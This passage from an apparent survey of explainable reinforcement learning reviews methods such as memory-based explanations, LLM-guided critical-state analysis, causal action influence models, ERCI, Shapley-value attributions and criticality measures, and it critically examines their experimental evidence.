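An agent can also produce explanations for other agents. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) used an agent with two learning systems, an ordinary neural network and a small memory for situations whose value the network predicted badly. After training, the agent performed the task once more while the program recorded which memories the agent relied on. The explanation was a short list of these memories, each giving the situation, its estimated value and the action the agent took.

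When a new agent came close to a listed situation, it took the listed action and adopted the listed value. The list is closer to a set of instructions than to a reason. Blakeman and Mareschal compare it to a cake recipe, which gives the main steps without explaining the chemistry.

The experiments tested the lists on two small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid harmful squares. The best of 12 trained agents supplied the list, and 12 new agents received it. The new agents solved both grids in about 250 episodes, a significant improvement over agents without a list.

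As a test of whether the choice of key decisions mattered, other agents received a list of the same length drawn at random from the memories the expert had used. On the grids, these agents did only slightly worse than those given the list of key decisions, and still learned much faster than agents with no list. Most of the benefit there evidently came from receiving some of an expert's memories, whichever they were. The choice mattered much more in a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, where agents with random memories did substantially worse (50 agents per group).

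Lists from an agent that was still learning made new agents learn quickly at first but usually lowered their final performance. The early part of the learning curve alone would therefore have made these explanations look helpful.

The comparison also gives the new agents an advantage unrelated to explanation. Their list came from the most successful agent in the original group, so they benefited from a search that 12 or 50 agents had already done. In MountainCar, the list made an agent more likely to find a good policy, but the best agents with and without a list performed about equally well.

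### Language models as analysts of lost games

These methods need someone to write the sentences or train the expert. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for this. Their method, ULTRA, starts with an agent that has stopped improving. A program turns records of its episodes into text, and the language model identifies the critical states, where the agent's action strongly affected its later rewards.

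In the video game Pong, for example, the model identified a moment in one episode when the agent's racket was too far to the left to reach the ball in time. This explains why the agent lost the point, using a moment before the final step. The explanation also depends on domain knowledge, because the model's instructions describe the rules of Pong and how to judge whether a state is critical.

Tan and colleagues used the analysis in two ways. The model suggested better actions for the critical states, which the agent then took whenever it met those states again. The model also rated the agent's actions there, and the program added the rating to the normal reward:

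$$r_t = r_t^{\text{Env}} + \alpha\, r_t^{\text{LLM}}$$

The weight $\alpha$, unrelated to the exponent in prioritised replay, was 0.5 in Pong and 0.1 in three simulated robot tasks. The table shows the average return over 100 episodes.

| Task | Original method | Suggested actions | Added rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hopper | 3,572 | 3,842 | 3,891 | 3,987 |
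| Walker2d | 3,640 | 3,804 | 3,957 | 4,206 |
| Ant | 5,865 | 6,024 | 6,102 | 6,250 |

Using both improved the robots' returns by between 7% and 16%. The added rewards helped more than the suggested actions in every task.

Tan and colleagues also replaced parts of the method. When another program chose the critical states and GPT-4o only supplied the rewards, the return in Pong fell from 0.5 to 0.4. When GPT-4o chose the states but the rewards came from a measure of novelty, the return fell to 0.35. In Hopper, the same replacements lowered the return by about 2% and 3%. GPT-4o's choice of states and its rewards both seem to contribute, though the differences in Pong are small compared with the reported spread of 0.1 to 0.2.

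How much the diagnoses contribute is less clear. A suggested action can be good even if the reason given for it is wrong, and a rating can guide the agent well without explaining why it lost. Pairing the ratings with analyses of unrelated episodes, as Lampinen and colleagues did with random sentences, would directly test whether the agent benefits from a correct account of its mistakes.

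## Causal graphs that link behaviour to reward

A diagnosis that attributes a result to an agent's mistake is correct only if the result would have changed without the mistake. An outcome category such as "speeding" does not show that weak braking was the cause, because the car might have broken the limit even if it had braked harder.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the car leaves the motorway at speed $u$, brakes with force $b$ and passes the school at speed

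$$v = u - g\,b$$

where $g$ is the road's grip, which is 1 on a dry road and 0.5 on ice. The car gets −1 if $v$ is above 30. A *causal graph* shows such dependencies as arrows. Here, arrows run from exit speed, braking and grip to the speed at the school, and from there to the reward. The graph and its equations together form a *structural causal model*.

An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the car always leaves the motorway at 70 and brakes with force 40, it passes the school at 30 on dry roads and 50 on icy ones. If one day in ten is icy, it gets the penalty on 10% of its drives. Making it leave the motorway at 50 removes the penalties, but making it brake with force 60 doesn't reduce them, because it would still pass the school at 40 on ice.

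A *counterfactual* is about one past drive. Yesterday the car exited at 70, braked with force 40 and passed the school at 50, so the road must have been icy. If the car had exited at 50 on that same icy road, it would have passed the school at 30, without a penalty.

People can easily infer the wrong cause from a log of past drives. If the car turns on its fog lights in fog and crashes more often in fog, drives with the fog lights on will end in a crash more often. But disabling the lights would not prevent those crashes. Fog is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

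*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim and Zhang, 2026) argues that every standard reinforcement-learning problem implicitly contains a structural causal model, though it is difficult to find out what that model is.

### Action influence models

One solution is to have a person draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II. Its *action influence model* has nine state variables and four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. Each arrow applies only when the agent takes a particular action. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains marines. The arrows end at the rewards for destroying enemy units and buildings.

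While the agent trains, a program learns the equations behind the arrows by regression. It draws stored steps at random and uses each one to update only the equations for the action taken in that step. For example, a step in which the agent built a depot improves the estimate of how the number of depots depends on the number of workers. The regression can change an arrow's strength, but it cannot add or reverse an arrow.

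To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. The chain runs from depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings. Long chains could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the first and last links.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the chain for the actual action with the chain for barracks. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot, and the equations give three as the best number for building barracks. The program therefore answers that building a depot was more desirable because it leads to more depots, and so to more destroyed units and buildings. The answer leaves out both numbers, so the user doesn't learn how many depots would have been enough.

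Madumal and colleagues only let people ask why the agent did or did not take an action, but an engineer could read the same chain backwards to explain a reward.

They tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four equal groups. One group watched the game without explanations. Another received explanations that named the variables an action was likely to increase, and the other two received causal explanations with different amounts of detail. Participants watched five clips and asked questions about them, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

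| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |

People given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034). Those given the detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from any other group. People without explanations scored barely above 8, the score for always answering "I don't know". When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages barely changed. Scored this way, the causal group predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly and the group without explanations about 4.2.

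People also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations, though not significantly easier to understand. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case a good explanation should not have raised trust.

The graph used in the experiment contained the researchers' own knowledge of StarCraft, such as the fact that armies depend on barracks. People who saw parts of it therefore also learned about the game, which may have helped them as much as the causal form of the explanations.

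### Explaining an action by what it enables

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues identified another weakness. The equations model the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it.

They also collected 240 explanations of agents' behaviour from 30 people, who often referred to what the agent would do next. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C.

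The *distal explanation model* includes both improvements. A small decision tree learns to imitate the agent's choices, and the conditions at its branches serve as reasons. The program keeps only the conditions that lie on the action's causal chain. A recurrent neural network predicts the later action that the current one enables. An explanation might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units and because more marines will enable it to attack.

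To answer a "why not" question, the program changes the values at the tree's branches until the tree selects the other action. In one example, the agent has three barracks, and the tree would select building another if the agent had 1.99. Barracks are counted in whole numbers, but the user can work out that the threshold is two.

The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the equations did in all six test environments. In MountainCar, it was right 89% of the time, compared with at most 70% for the equations. But the tree is an imitation of the agent's network, so an explanation based on it may not reflect how the network chose the action.

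Ninety people then worked through three StarCraft scenarios, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal ones only in the building task. In that task, participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting what it would do. Knowing what the agent is preparing for may be especially useful when you have to work with it.

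The original causal explanations did worse than one might have expected from the 2019 experiment. They were significantly better than giving no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and a second statistical test for that scenario fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

### Learning the arrows from data

Madumal and colleagues drew all these graphs by hand and acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger domains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) instead uses a program that learns the arrows from stored steps. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second's next value when all the other current variables are known. The direction is clear because the cause comes one step before the effect. In an artificial environment where the links were known, the method recovered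 them with 99.3% accuracy.

A person still has to choose the variables. For a StarCraft task in which the agent received a reward of 1 for each new marine, Yu and colleagues used six variables instead of the hundreds in the original game.

The learned graph had no arrow from the number of workers to money, although anyone who knew the game would have drawn one, since more workers collect more minerals. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not explored building workers enough to reveal the link. The missing arrow is an error when explaining why the agent earned so little, because more workers would have brought in more money. But the graph may help explain why the agent built so few workers, since the agent's experience gave it little evidence that they were worth building.

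Yu and colleagues used the same causal model to train the agent and explain its decisions. The agent learned roughly as well as it did with less readable models, but Yu and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

Tying each arrow to an action also becomes less useful when a player controls many units at once. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) therefore links the numbers of each type of unit directly. Experts choose these variables for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. For each pair, the program estimates how a change in one would affect the other with the remaining variables held fixed. It draws an arrow if nearly all the estimates have the same sign. This assumes that the list includes every important confounder.

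Eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in a game. They got all eight answers right with the graphs, and four of eight when they could look at earlier states and Shapley values for each feature instead. Zhang and colleagues treat this evidence as exploratory because the group was small. They also say that the graphs are stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

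### ERCI: from action patterns to replay weights

Explanation-aware replay sorts an agent's experience by label. *ERCI* instead uses estimated causes of the return to choose what the agent practises, so its explanations guide the agent's training as well as informing people.

The program first cuts the sequence of actions in each episode into recurring patterns, using two rounds of clustering. A pattern might be a change to the left lane or an acceleration past another car. The first round groups stretches in which the parts of the action, such as steering and acceleration, vary together in similar ways. It penalises frequent switches between groups, so neighbouring steps tend to stay together. The second round merges similar stretches even if one is slower than the other.

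Each episode then becomes a row of ones and zeros showing which patterns occurred, plus its cumulative reward. The Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI) algorithm looks for links among the patterns and the reward. As *Integrating causal discovery and clinically-relevant insights to explore directional relationships* explains, GFCI first adds and removes links to find a graph that fits the data without becoming too complex. It then runs independence tests and removes links that the data do not support.

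After correcting the uncertain links, the program estimates the strength $\tau_i$ of each one. It multiplies the strengths along each path from a pattern $A$ to the return $R$, then adds up the paths:

$$\tau_{\text{path}} = \prod_i \tau_i \qquad\qquad \tau_{A \to R} = \sum_{\text{path} \in P} \tau_{\text{path}}$$

Suppose changing lane has a direct effect of 0.3 on the return. It also has an effect of 0.5 on acceleration, which has an effect of 0.4 on the return. The total strength is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

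Finally, the program turns the strengths into positive weights with the softmax function and replays steps with higher weights more often. The influence of these weights declines slowly at first, to 87% of its initial value halfway through training, and reaches zero at the end.

Softmax can give harmful patterns too little weight. If a manoeuvre that leads to crashes has a strength of −0.5, it would get a lower weight than one with no effect. Yet in the paper's example, the agent should pay more attention to the manoeuvre that led to an accident. The paper does not specify whether the program ignores the minus sign.

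### What ERCI gained

The experiments used two algorithms, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG, on three driving tasks and two simulated robot tasks. They focused on the first 1,000 training episodes. The table shows average scores.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with ERCI | TD3 | TD3 with ERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 25 | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Intersection | 19 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Racetrack | 20 | 33 | 62 | 72 |
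| Reacher | −20 | −18 | −14 | −13 |
| Humanoid | 282 | 324 | 305 | 343 |

ERCI improved every average score, by a mean of 20.70% for DDPG and 8.92% for TD3. The DDPG figure depends heavily on Racetrack, where the score rose by 65%; the mean gain on the other four tasks was about 8.5%.

The paper also claims a 15% advantage over "other state-of-the-art approaches". This figure seems to be the mean of 20.70% and 8.92%, in which case it measures only ERCI's gain over the algorithms it was added to.

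Adding the causal weights to prioritised replay improved scores by an average of 24.52% for DDPG and 10.88% for TD3, although TD3's score on Highway fell from 27 to 24. DDPG's largest gain was on Humanoid, from 242 to 400, but prioritised replay was a weak baseline there, since DDPG scored 282 without it.

The scores are averages of several trials, but the paper gives neither the number of trials nor the spread, so a one-point difference on Highway could be due to chance. Like the driving experiments with clusters, these experiments also lacked a control, which in this case would have given the same strengths to the wrong patterns.

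### How causal are ERCI's links?

GFCI marks the links it cannot interpret with certainty, and ERCI then replaces these marks with simpler interpretations. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects*, an astronomy paper that uses a related algorithm, explains the marks.

| Link in the graph | Meaning | ERCI's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One-way arrow | The first variable is a cause of the second | Keeps it |
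| Arrow with a circle at its start | The first causes the second, or a hidden variable causes both | Assumes a cause |
| Circles at both ends | Either may cause the other, or a hidden variable may cause both | Treats the pattern that usually comes first as the cause |
| Two-way arrow | A hidden variable causes both | Leaves it out |

According to the paper, assuming a cause may mean including "some non-causal associations". In the earlier example, GFCI might not determine whether fog lights cause crashes or fog causes both. ERCI would then treat the lights as the cause. Ordering events by time doesn't solve this, because the lights come on before the crash in either case.

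Such confounders are likely because the graph contains only action patterns and the return, not the situation. A car brakes more in heavy traffic, and heavy traffic may also lower its return. ERCI could then treat braking as harmful even when it prevents crashes.

Leaving out two-way arrows is easier to defend, because such an arrow means that neither variable causes the other (*Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs*, 2023). But the same paper also notes that a one-way arrow may reflect an indirect cause, and that a hidden variable may still account for part of the association. The strength of a link that ERCI keeps may therefore be partly spurious.

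Multiplying and adding the strengths also assumes that effects combine in a simple way. If accelerating helps only after a lane change, no single number describes its effect on the return.

ERCI demonstrated its explanations on 300 simulated overtakes, with no human participants. It divided them into preparing, changing lane, accelerating and returning to the original lane. The last three had links to the result. Preparation may well be necessary for overtaking, but it had no link because it hardly varied between runs, so the data could not reveal its effect. The same problem arose with the StarCraft workers.

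The graph also had a two-way link between changing lane and accelerating, which the paper attributes to a hidden variable, the intention to overtake. The algorithm can suggest that such a variable exists, but a person has to name it. The link fits poorly with the paper's motivating example, in which giving up an earlier stage of the overtake prevents a later one. The earlier stage would then be a cause of the later one, but a two-way link means that neither causes the other.

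### Knowledge put in and evidence obtained

Hand-drawn graphs have the opposite problem. Their arrows can express real knowledge of the game, but the explanation then repeats what the graph's designer already believed. If the designer of a driving graph leaves out ice, regression won't add it as a cause of speeding.

| Method | Source of the arrows | What people supply | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
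| Action influence models | A person | Variables and arrows | Prediction of actions; 120 participants |
| Distal explanations | A person | Variables and arrows | Prediction of actions; 90 participants |
| Yu and colleagues | Independence tests | Variables and the parts of the reward | Recovery of known links; learning curves |
| Zhang and colleagues | Estimated effects | Variables | Prediction of actions; 8 experts |
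| ERCI | GFCI and fixed corrections | Clustering settings, correction rules and names for patterns | Training scores; 300 simulated overtakes |

ERCI needs the least knowledge of the task but has the weakest evidence that its explanations help people. The methods with the largest human studies depend most on a designer who already understands the game.

Most of these tests do not show whether the arrows are causal, because a model can predict an agent's next action from correlations alone. In a small version of MicroRTS, Zhang and colleagues' graphs predicted actions with 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for an ordinary decision tree that was not meant to represent causes. In CartPole, the tree was more accurate, at 94% compared with 91% for the graphs.

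Stability is no better as a test. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its causal explanations varied 82% less between similar states than random explanations did, but an explanation that always gave the same cause would not vary at all, even when that cause was wrong.

A more direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for one prediction, that building more heavy units would leave the enemy with fewer. When they simulated the change, one of the heavy units destroyed an enemy one.

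Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, base their method on simulated changes. They argue that observation alone works poorly in traffic because drivers affect each other only occasionally and the causal links keep changing. They evaluated their method on 3,396 scenes from real driving data. ERCI's overtakes took place in a simulator, so its developers could have rerun them without the acceleration to see how many still succeeded.

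## What a result depended on: changing the agent's information or actions

Rerunning a simulation with one thing changed can produce an explanation as well as test one. If a car gets a lower return when it can't see the speed limit, its return depended on that information. Similarly, if replacing its actions at a junction with random ones lowers the return, the return depended on what it did there. Methods that measure these differences don't need outcome categories or a causal graph.

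### Shapley values

Hiding one feature at a time can give the wrong answer when two features carry the same information. Suppose a car can read the speed limit from a sign or from road markings. Hiding either one alone changes nothing, but hiding both may make the car speed. Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of features.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate how Shapley values divide credit in game theory with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority and gets the credit. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

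In general, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all players and $v(C)$ is what the group $C$ achieves. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $C$ have joined before player $i$.

The values add up to the difference between what the whole group achieves and what an empty group achieves. Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal values, and a player who never changes the result gets 0. Only this way of dividing the credit meets these requirements and a further condition about combining games.

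### Two features on a road sign

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) used this method to explain returns. The players are the features of a state, and $v(C)$ is the agent's expected return from that state when it sees only the features in $C$. It sees all features in every other state, so any change in the return comes from how it acts in this state.

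Their 2025 paper uses the example of the vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, where both turns are equally good, the direction and the distance both get a value of 0. At the second, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Each action has a reward of −1, and reaching the destination adds 10, so turning left brings a return of 9. Turning right takes the vehicle off the map and brings a return of −1. The expected return from turning at random is 4.

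The table shows the expected return at the second junction for two vehicles. One follows the arrow and ignores the distance, while the other can also recognise the junction by its distance.

| What the vehicle sees | Uses the direction only | Can use either feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 9 | 9 |
| Direction | 9 | 9 |
| Distance | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

For the first vehicle, seeing the direction adds 5 whether or not it already sees the distance. The direction gets a value of 5 and the distance gets 0. For the second vehicle, whichever feature it sees first adds 5 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 2.5.

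A feature can also lower the return. In a simulated taxi task, the agent must pick up a passenger before driving to the destination. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the destination before the pick-up had a negative value. If the agent sees the destination but not the passenger's location, it is more likely to set off for the destination without the passenger.

These values explain one state at a time. The 2023 paper measures how much a feature matters overall by hiding it in every state and averaging the resulting values over the states the agent visits. In a small grid, the agent's horizontal position had an overall value of 1.43 and its vertical position 0.64.

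### Acting on incomplete information

The table assumes that we know what each vehicle does when part of the sign is missing. A trained policy doesn't settle this, because its input is a complete state. Beechey and colleagues fill the gap with an average:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

The sum covers the states that match $s$ in the visible features, and $p^{\pi}$ weights them by how often the agent visits them. For example, the vehicle sees "2 miles" only at the second junction, where it turns left, so under the formula it turns left when that distance is the only visible feature.

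The formula uses only the states that the vehicle visits and its actions there. These are the same for both vehicles in the table, so both get 2.5 for each feature. The distance receives half the credit even if the vehicle's network ignores it. Painting over the distances on the real signs would not change how such a vehicle drives. The value shows how much the information in a feature helps to reproduce the agent's behaviour, not how much the agent uses it.

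The alternative method replaces each hidden feature with a value drawn from all the states the agent visits, even if the value doesn't fit the visible features. An unused feature then always gets 0, as it should for the first vehicle. But the method may have to evaluate the policy at a sign that points right and reads "2 miles", which the vehicle never meets. In the driving tasks, it could produce a school road with a motorway's speed limit. A neural network will still choose an action there, but its choice reveals little about how it drives on real school roads.

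Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach for this reason, though their theory allows either. An engineer who reads the values needs to know which approach produced them.

### Explaining a prediction by mistake

Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to the agent's value function. This looks like a way to explain returns, because the value function estimates them, but it explains the estimate instead. The two calculations differ in what happens when a feature is missing:

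$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}[G \mid s] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{V}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

The first lets the agent act without the feature in state $s$ and measures the return $G$. The second averages the estimates $\hat{V}$ of all the states that match the visible features, without changing the agent's actions.

Beechey and colleagues show the difference in a grid with two rows, where going north is the best action everywhere. The return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper one. An observer who doesn't know the agent's position would predict 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the row contributes nothing to the agent's performance, because the agent goes north and earns 8 whatever it sees. An engineer might wrongly conclude from the negative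 value that seeing its row makes the agent do worse.

Explaining an agent's prediction can also lead to the opposite mistake, where information that matters to the result gets no credit. A perfect player of noughts and crosses always draws against a perfect opponent, so it predicts a return of 0 from every position. No square can change that prediction, so every square gets a value of 0. But a player that can't see the opponent's two marks in a line may fail to block and lose. When Beechey and colleagues explained the return instead, the squares with those two marks got the highest values.

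A feature can have opposite effects on the return and the prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to guess two letters, each A or B. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA. This clue contributes positively to the return because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its contribution to the prediction is negative because a clue of 0 would have left only BB, and the predicted result would have been better.

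### The cost of trying every combination

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact values for a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper, which they describe as close to the limit of what is feasible. This version has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which give 65,536 combinations. Each combination may require an average over all the states, so one explanation can involve more than 11 billion terms.

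In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead. Their method, FastSVERL, explains a return using three networks. The first learns what the agent would do with any combination of features hidden, the second learns what return those actions would produce, and the third learns the Shapley values. After training, the third network can estimate the Shapley values for a new state without going through the combinations again.

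In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error between the estimates and the exact values fell below 0.01 for all three networks. However, errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate.

They also tried versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Each version took roughly the same number of training updates, between 1.1 and 1.3 million for the first network and between 0.7 and 0.8 million for the Shapley network. In these experiments, they explained only the agent's choice of action, not its return. Nobody can calculate the exact values for games of this size, so the results show that the networks converged but not that their outputs were correct.

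An engineer may want explanations while the agent is still learning and its policy keeps changing. Beechey and Şimşek tested explanations of predictions in this setting by training the explanation networks together with the agent. With one or two updates to these networks per policy update, their error rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. The networks can therefore remain fairly accurate as the agent learns, but this requires much more computation.

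### How much random actions would cost

Shapley values show which information a return depended on. To find the moments it depended on, we can change the agent's actions instead. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, by Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), defines the *criticality* of time step $t$ as the expected loss if random actions replace the agent's own for $n$ steps:

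$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

The policy $\pi'(t,n)$ acts at random from step $t$ to step $t+n-1$ and then returns to the agent's policy $\pi$. The car that drives slowly past the school with probability 0.9 had an expected return of 1.7. Choosing at random between slow and fast would give 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so the criticality of one random action there is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. On an empty motorway, where both speeds are legal and equally good, the criticality would be 0.

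To estimate criticality, a program runs the agent up to step $t$ and saves the state of the simulator. It lets the agent continue as usual and records the return. Then it reloads the saved state many times, each time replacing the next $n$ actions with random ones, and averages the returns. It stops when the margin of error is small enough. Criticality is in the same units as the reward, so an engineer who knows what a penalty of 1 means can interpret it.

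However, the measure can miss the agent's own mistakes. Suppose another car always drives fast past the school and gets −1. Random actions would give it 0.5, so the criticality is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. A search for moments of high criticality would skip the school, even though the car goes wrong there. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that criticality is low where the policy is bad. They considered comparing the agent with an optimal policy, which is usually unknown, but decided to use the agent's own.

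Estimating criticality is too slow for live supervision, so Grushin and colleagues used a quick substitute based on the gap between the Q-values or probabilities of the agent's best and worst actions. They worked out how the substitute relates to actual criticality from 1,000 sampled moments for each agent and game. They then converted the substitute into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit, with 95% confidence.

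They tested this on APE-X and A3C agents in the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. The loss stayed within the estimated bound in 93% to 100% of held-out moments, depending on the agent, the game and the number of random actions.

In Beamrider, a shooting game, the margins also shrank before the agent was destroyed. With a limit of 1 on the expected loss, A3C's margin averaged 9.2 actions over the game but 2.5 actions one step before the agent was destroyed. The corresponding averages for APE-X were 4.7 and 2.0.

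In their abstract, Grushin and colleagues highlight that 47% of A3C's losses came in the riskiest 5% of moments, and suggest that supervising only those moments could prevent about half of its errors. For APE-X, the figure was 22%. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, but they describe the moment just before the agent was destroyed, when it may have been too late for a supervisor to help. They did not test whether intervening would have saved the agent, and they left studies with human operators to future work.

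### Learning to pick out decisive moments

Criticality measures how much a given moment matters, but a long episode has thousands of moments to check. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find the critical ones. Their method, the Deep State Identifier, needs only videos of episodes and their returns. It doesn't use the agent's actions or the internals of its policy.

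One network learns to predict the return from a video. A second, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and the frames are then dimmed according to their scores. If $s$ is the video, $m$ is the list of scores and $\ell$ is the error in predicting the return, the detector learns to minimise

$$\lambda_s\,\ell(s \circ m) + \lambda_r \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_v\,\ell\bigl(s \circ (1-m)\bigr)$$

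The first term rewards the detector for keeping frames that predict the return, and the second for keeping few frames. The third rewards it when the frames it leaves out predict the return poorly. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the three terms.

Liu and colleagues first tested the detector in a grid world, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. People had marked the frames they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picked up the key. Measured against their choices, the detector had an F1 score of 80%, compared with 69% when it used only the first term. It also scored opening a door higher when the agent already had the key (81) than when it didn't (67). Nobody had told the detector what a key was for, though people needed to know this to check its answers.

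The method can also show why two agents with similar success get different results. Liu and colleagues compared two agents that both reached the ball, but one always entered the wrong room after picking up the key. They trained the networks to tell the agents apart instead of predicting returns, and the detector gave its highest scores to the frames in the wrong room.

A frame may predict a return without having influenced it. So Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's actions in Pong at the 30 highest-scoring frames and measured how far its win rate fell. For comparison, they did the same at 30 randomly chosen frames. The table shows both falls in percentage points.

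| Agent under test | Random frames | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data | 55 | 78 | 86 |
| New random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Different amount of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Different network design | 50 | 40 | 77 |

The 78-point fall should be judged against the 55-point fall caused by disrupting the agent at random frames. (The paper prints the 55 without a minus sign, presumably by mistake.) On agents it had not seen, the detector trained on one agent did worse than random choice, apparently because it had learned which frames mattered for that one agent rather than which moments matter in Pong generally. Training on several agents solved this problem.

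The same test allows a comparison with EDGE, a method from 2021. As Grushin and colleagues describe it, EDGE trains a separate model on many episodes to predict the total reward, then analyses how much each action influenced the prediction. Unlike the Deep State Identifier, EDGE needs the agent's actions and access to the agent's policy. Liu and colleagues quote a fall of 65 points for EDGE and, using their figure of 78 for the Deep State Identifier, claim an improvement of about 19%.

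This comparison is doubtful because Liu and colleagues took EDGE's figure from its own paper instead of running the method again. That paper also reported falls of 20 to 30 points for four older methods, much smaller than the 55 they got from random frames. Either all four methods were considerably worse than chance, or the two sets of experiments differed in a way that affects the results. If the experiments differed, the 65 and the 78 are not comparable.

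Liu and colleagues also used the detector to help an agent learn with a multi-step version of DQN, which adds up several rewards before relying on an estimate of what follows. In the Atari game Seaquest, the detector set the number of steps so that each sum ended at the most critical state within the next five. The average return rose to 4,147, from 1,987 with a fixed five steps. But searching for a good number of steps by trial and error gave 3,937, and the difference between that and the detector's result is smaller than the spread of either.

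### From a time step to a reason

These methods need less knowledge of the task than labelled categories do. They can show that a return depended on the speed limit or on the action at step 143 without anyone having to write down the traffic rules. But to explain the result, someone still has to watch the recording, notice that the car was leaving the motorway at step 143, and work out why that mattered. A label such as "school-road limit" identifies the broken rule, but not the moment when the car could still have avoided breaking it.

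Numbers attached to features are also easy to misread. In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that unopened squares with mines under them lowered the return. This may have been because seeing such a square made the agent more likely to open it, and Shapley values they calculated for the agent's choice of action supported that explanation. Their 2025 paper also corrects a mistake in the 2023 one, where they had swapped the contributions of the taxi's horizontal and vertical positions and still found a plausible explanation for them. They warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, and they call for user studies.

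The main advantage over labels is that an engineer can check the answer by intervening. If the detector picks step 143, the engineer can change the action there and see whether the return changes. The Pong results show that this check needs a comparison with randomly chosen steps. Grushin and colleagues point out that tests like this one, which cover only the steps a method selected, tend to overlook important moments it missed, so they sampled moments with both high and low scores.

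Random actions are also better for showing what a success depended on than for finding the cause of a failure. If a car has already got −1, the engineer needs to know which action would have avoided the penalty, and that means trying specific alternatives, such as leaving the motorway at 50 instead of 70.

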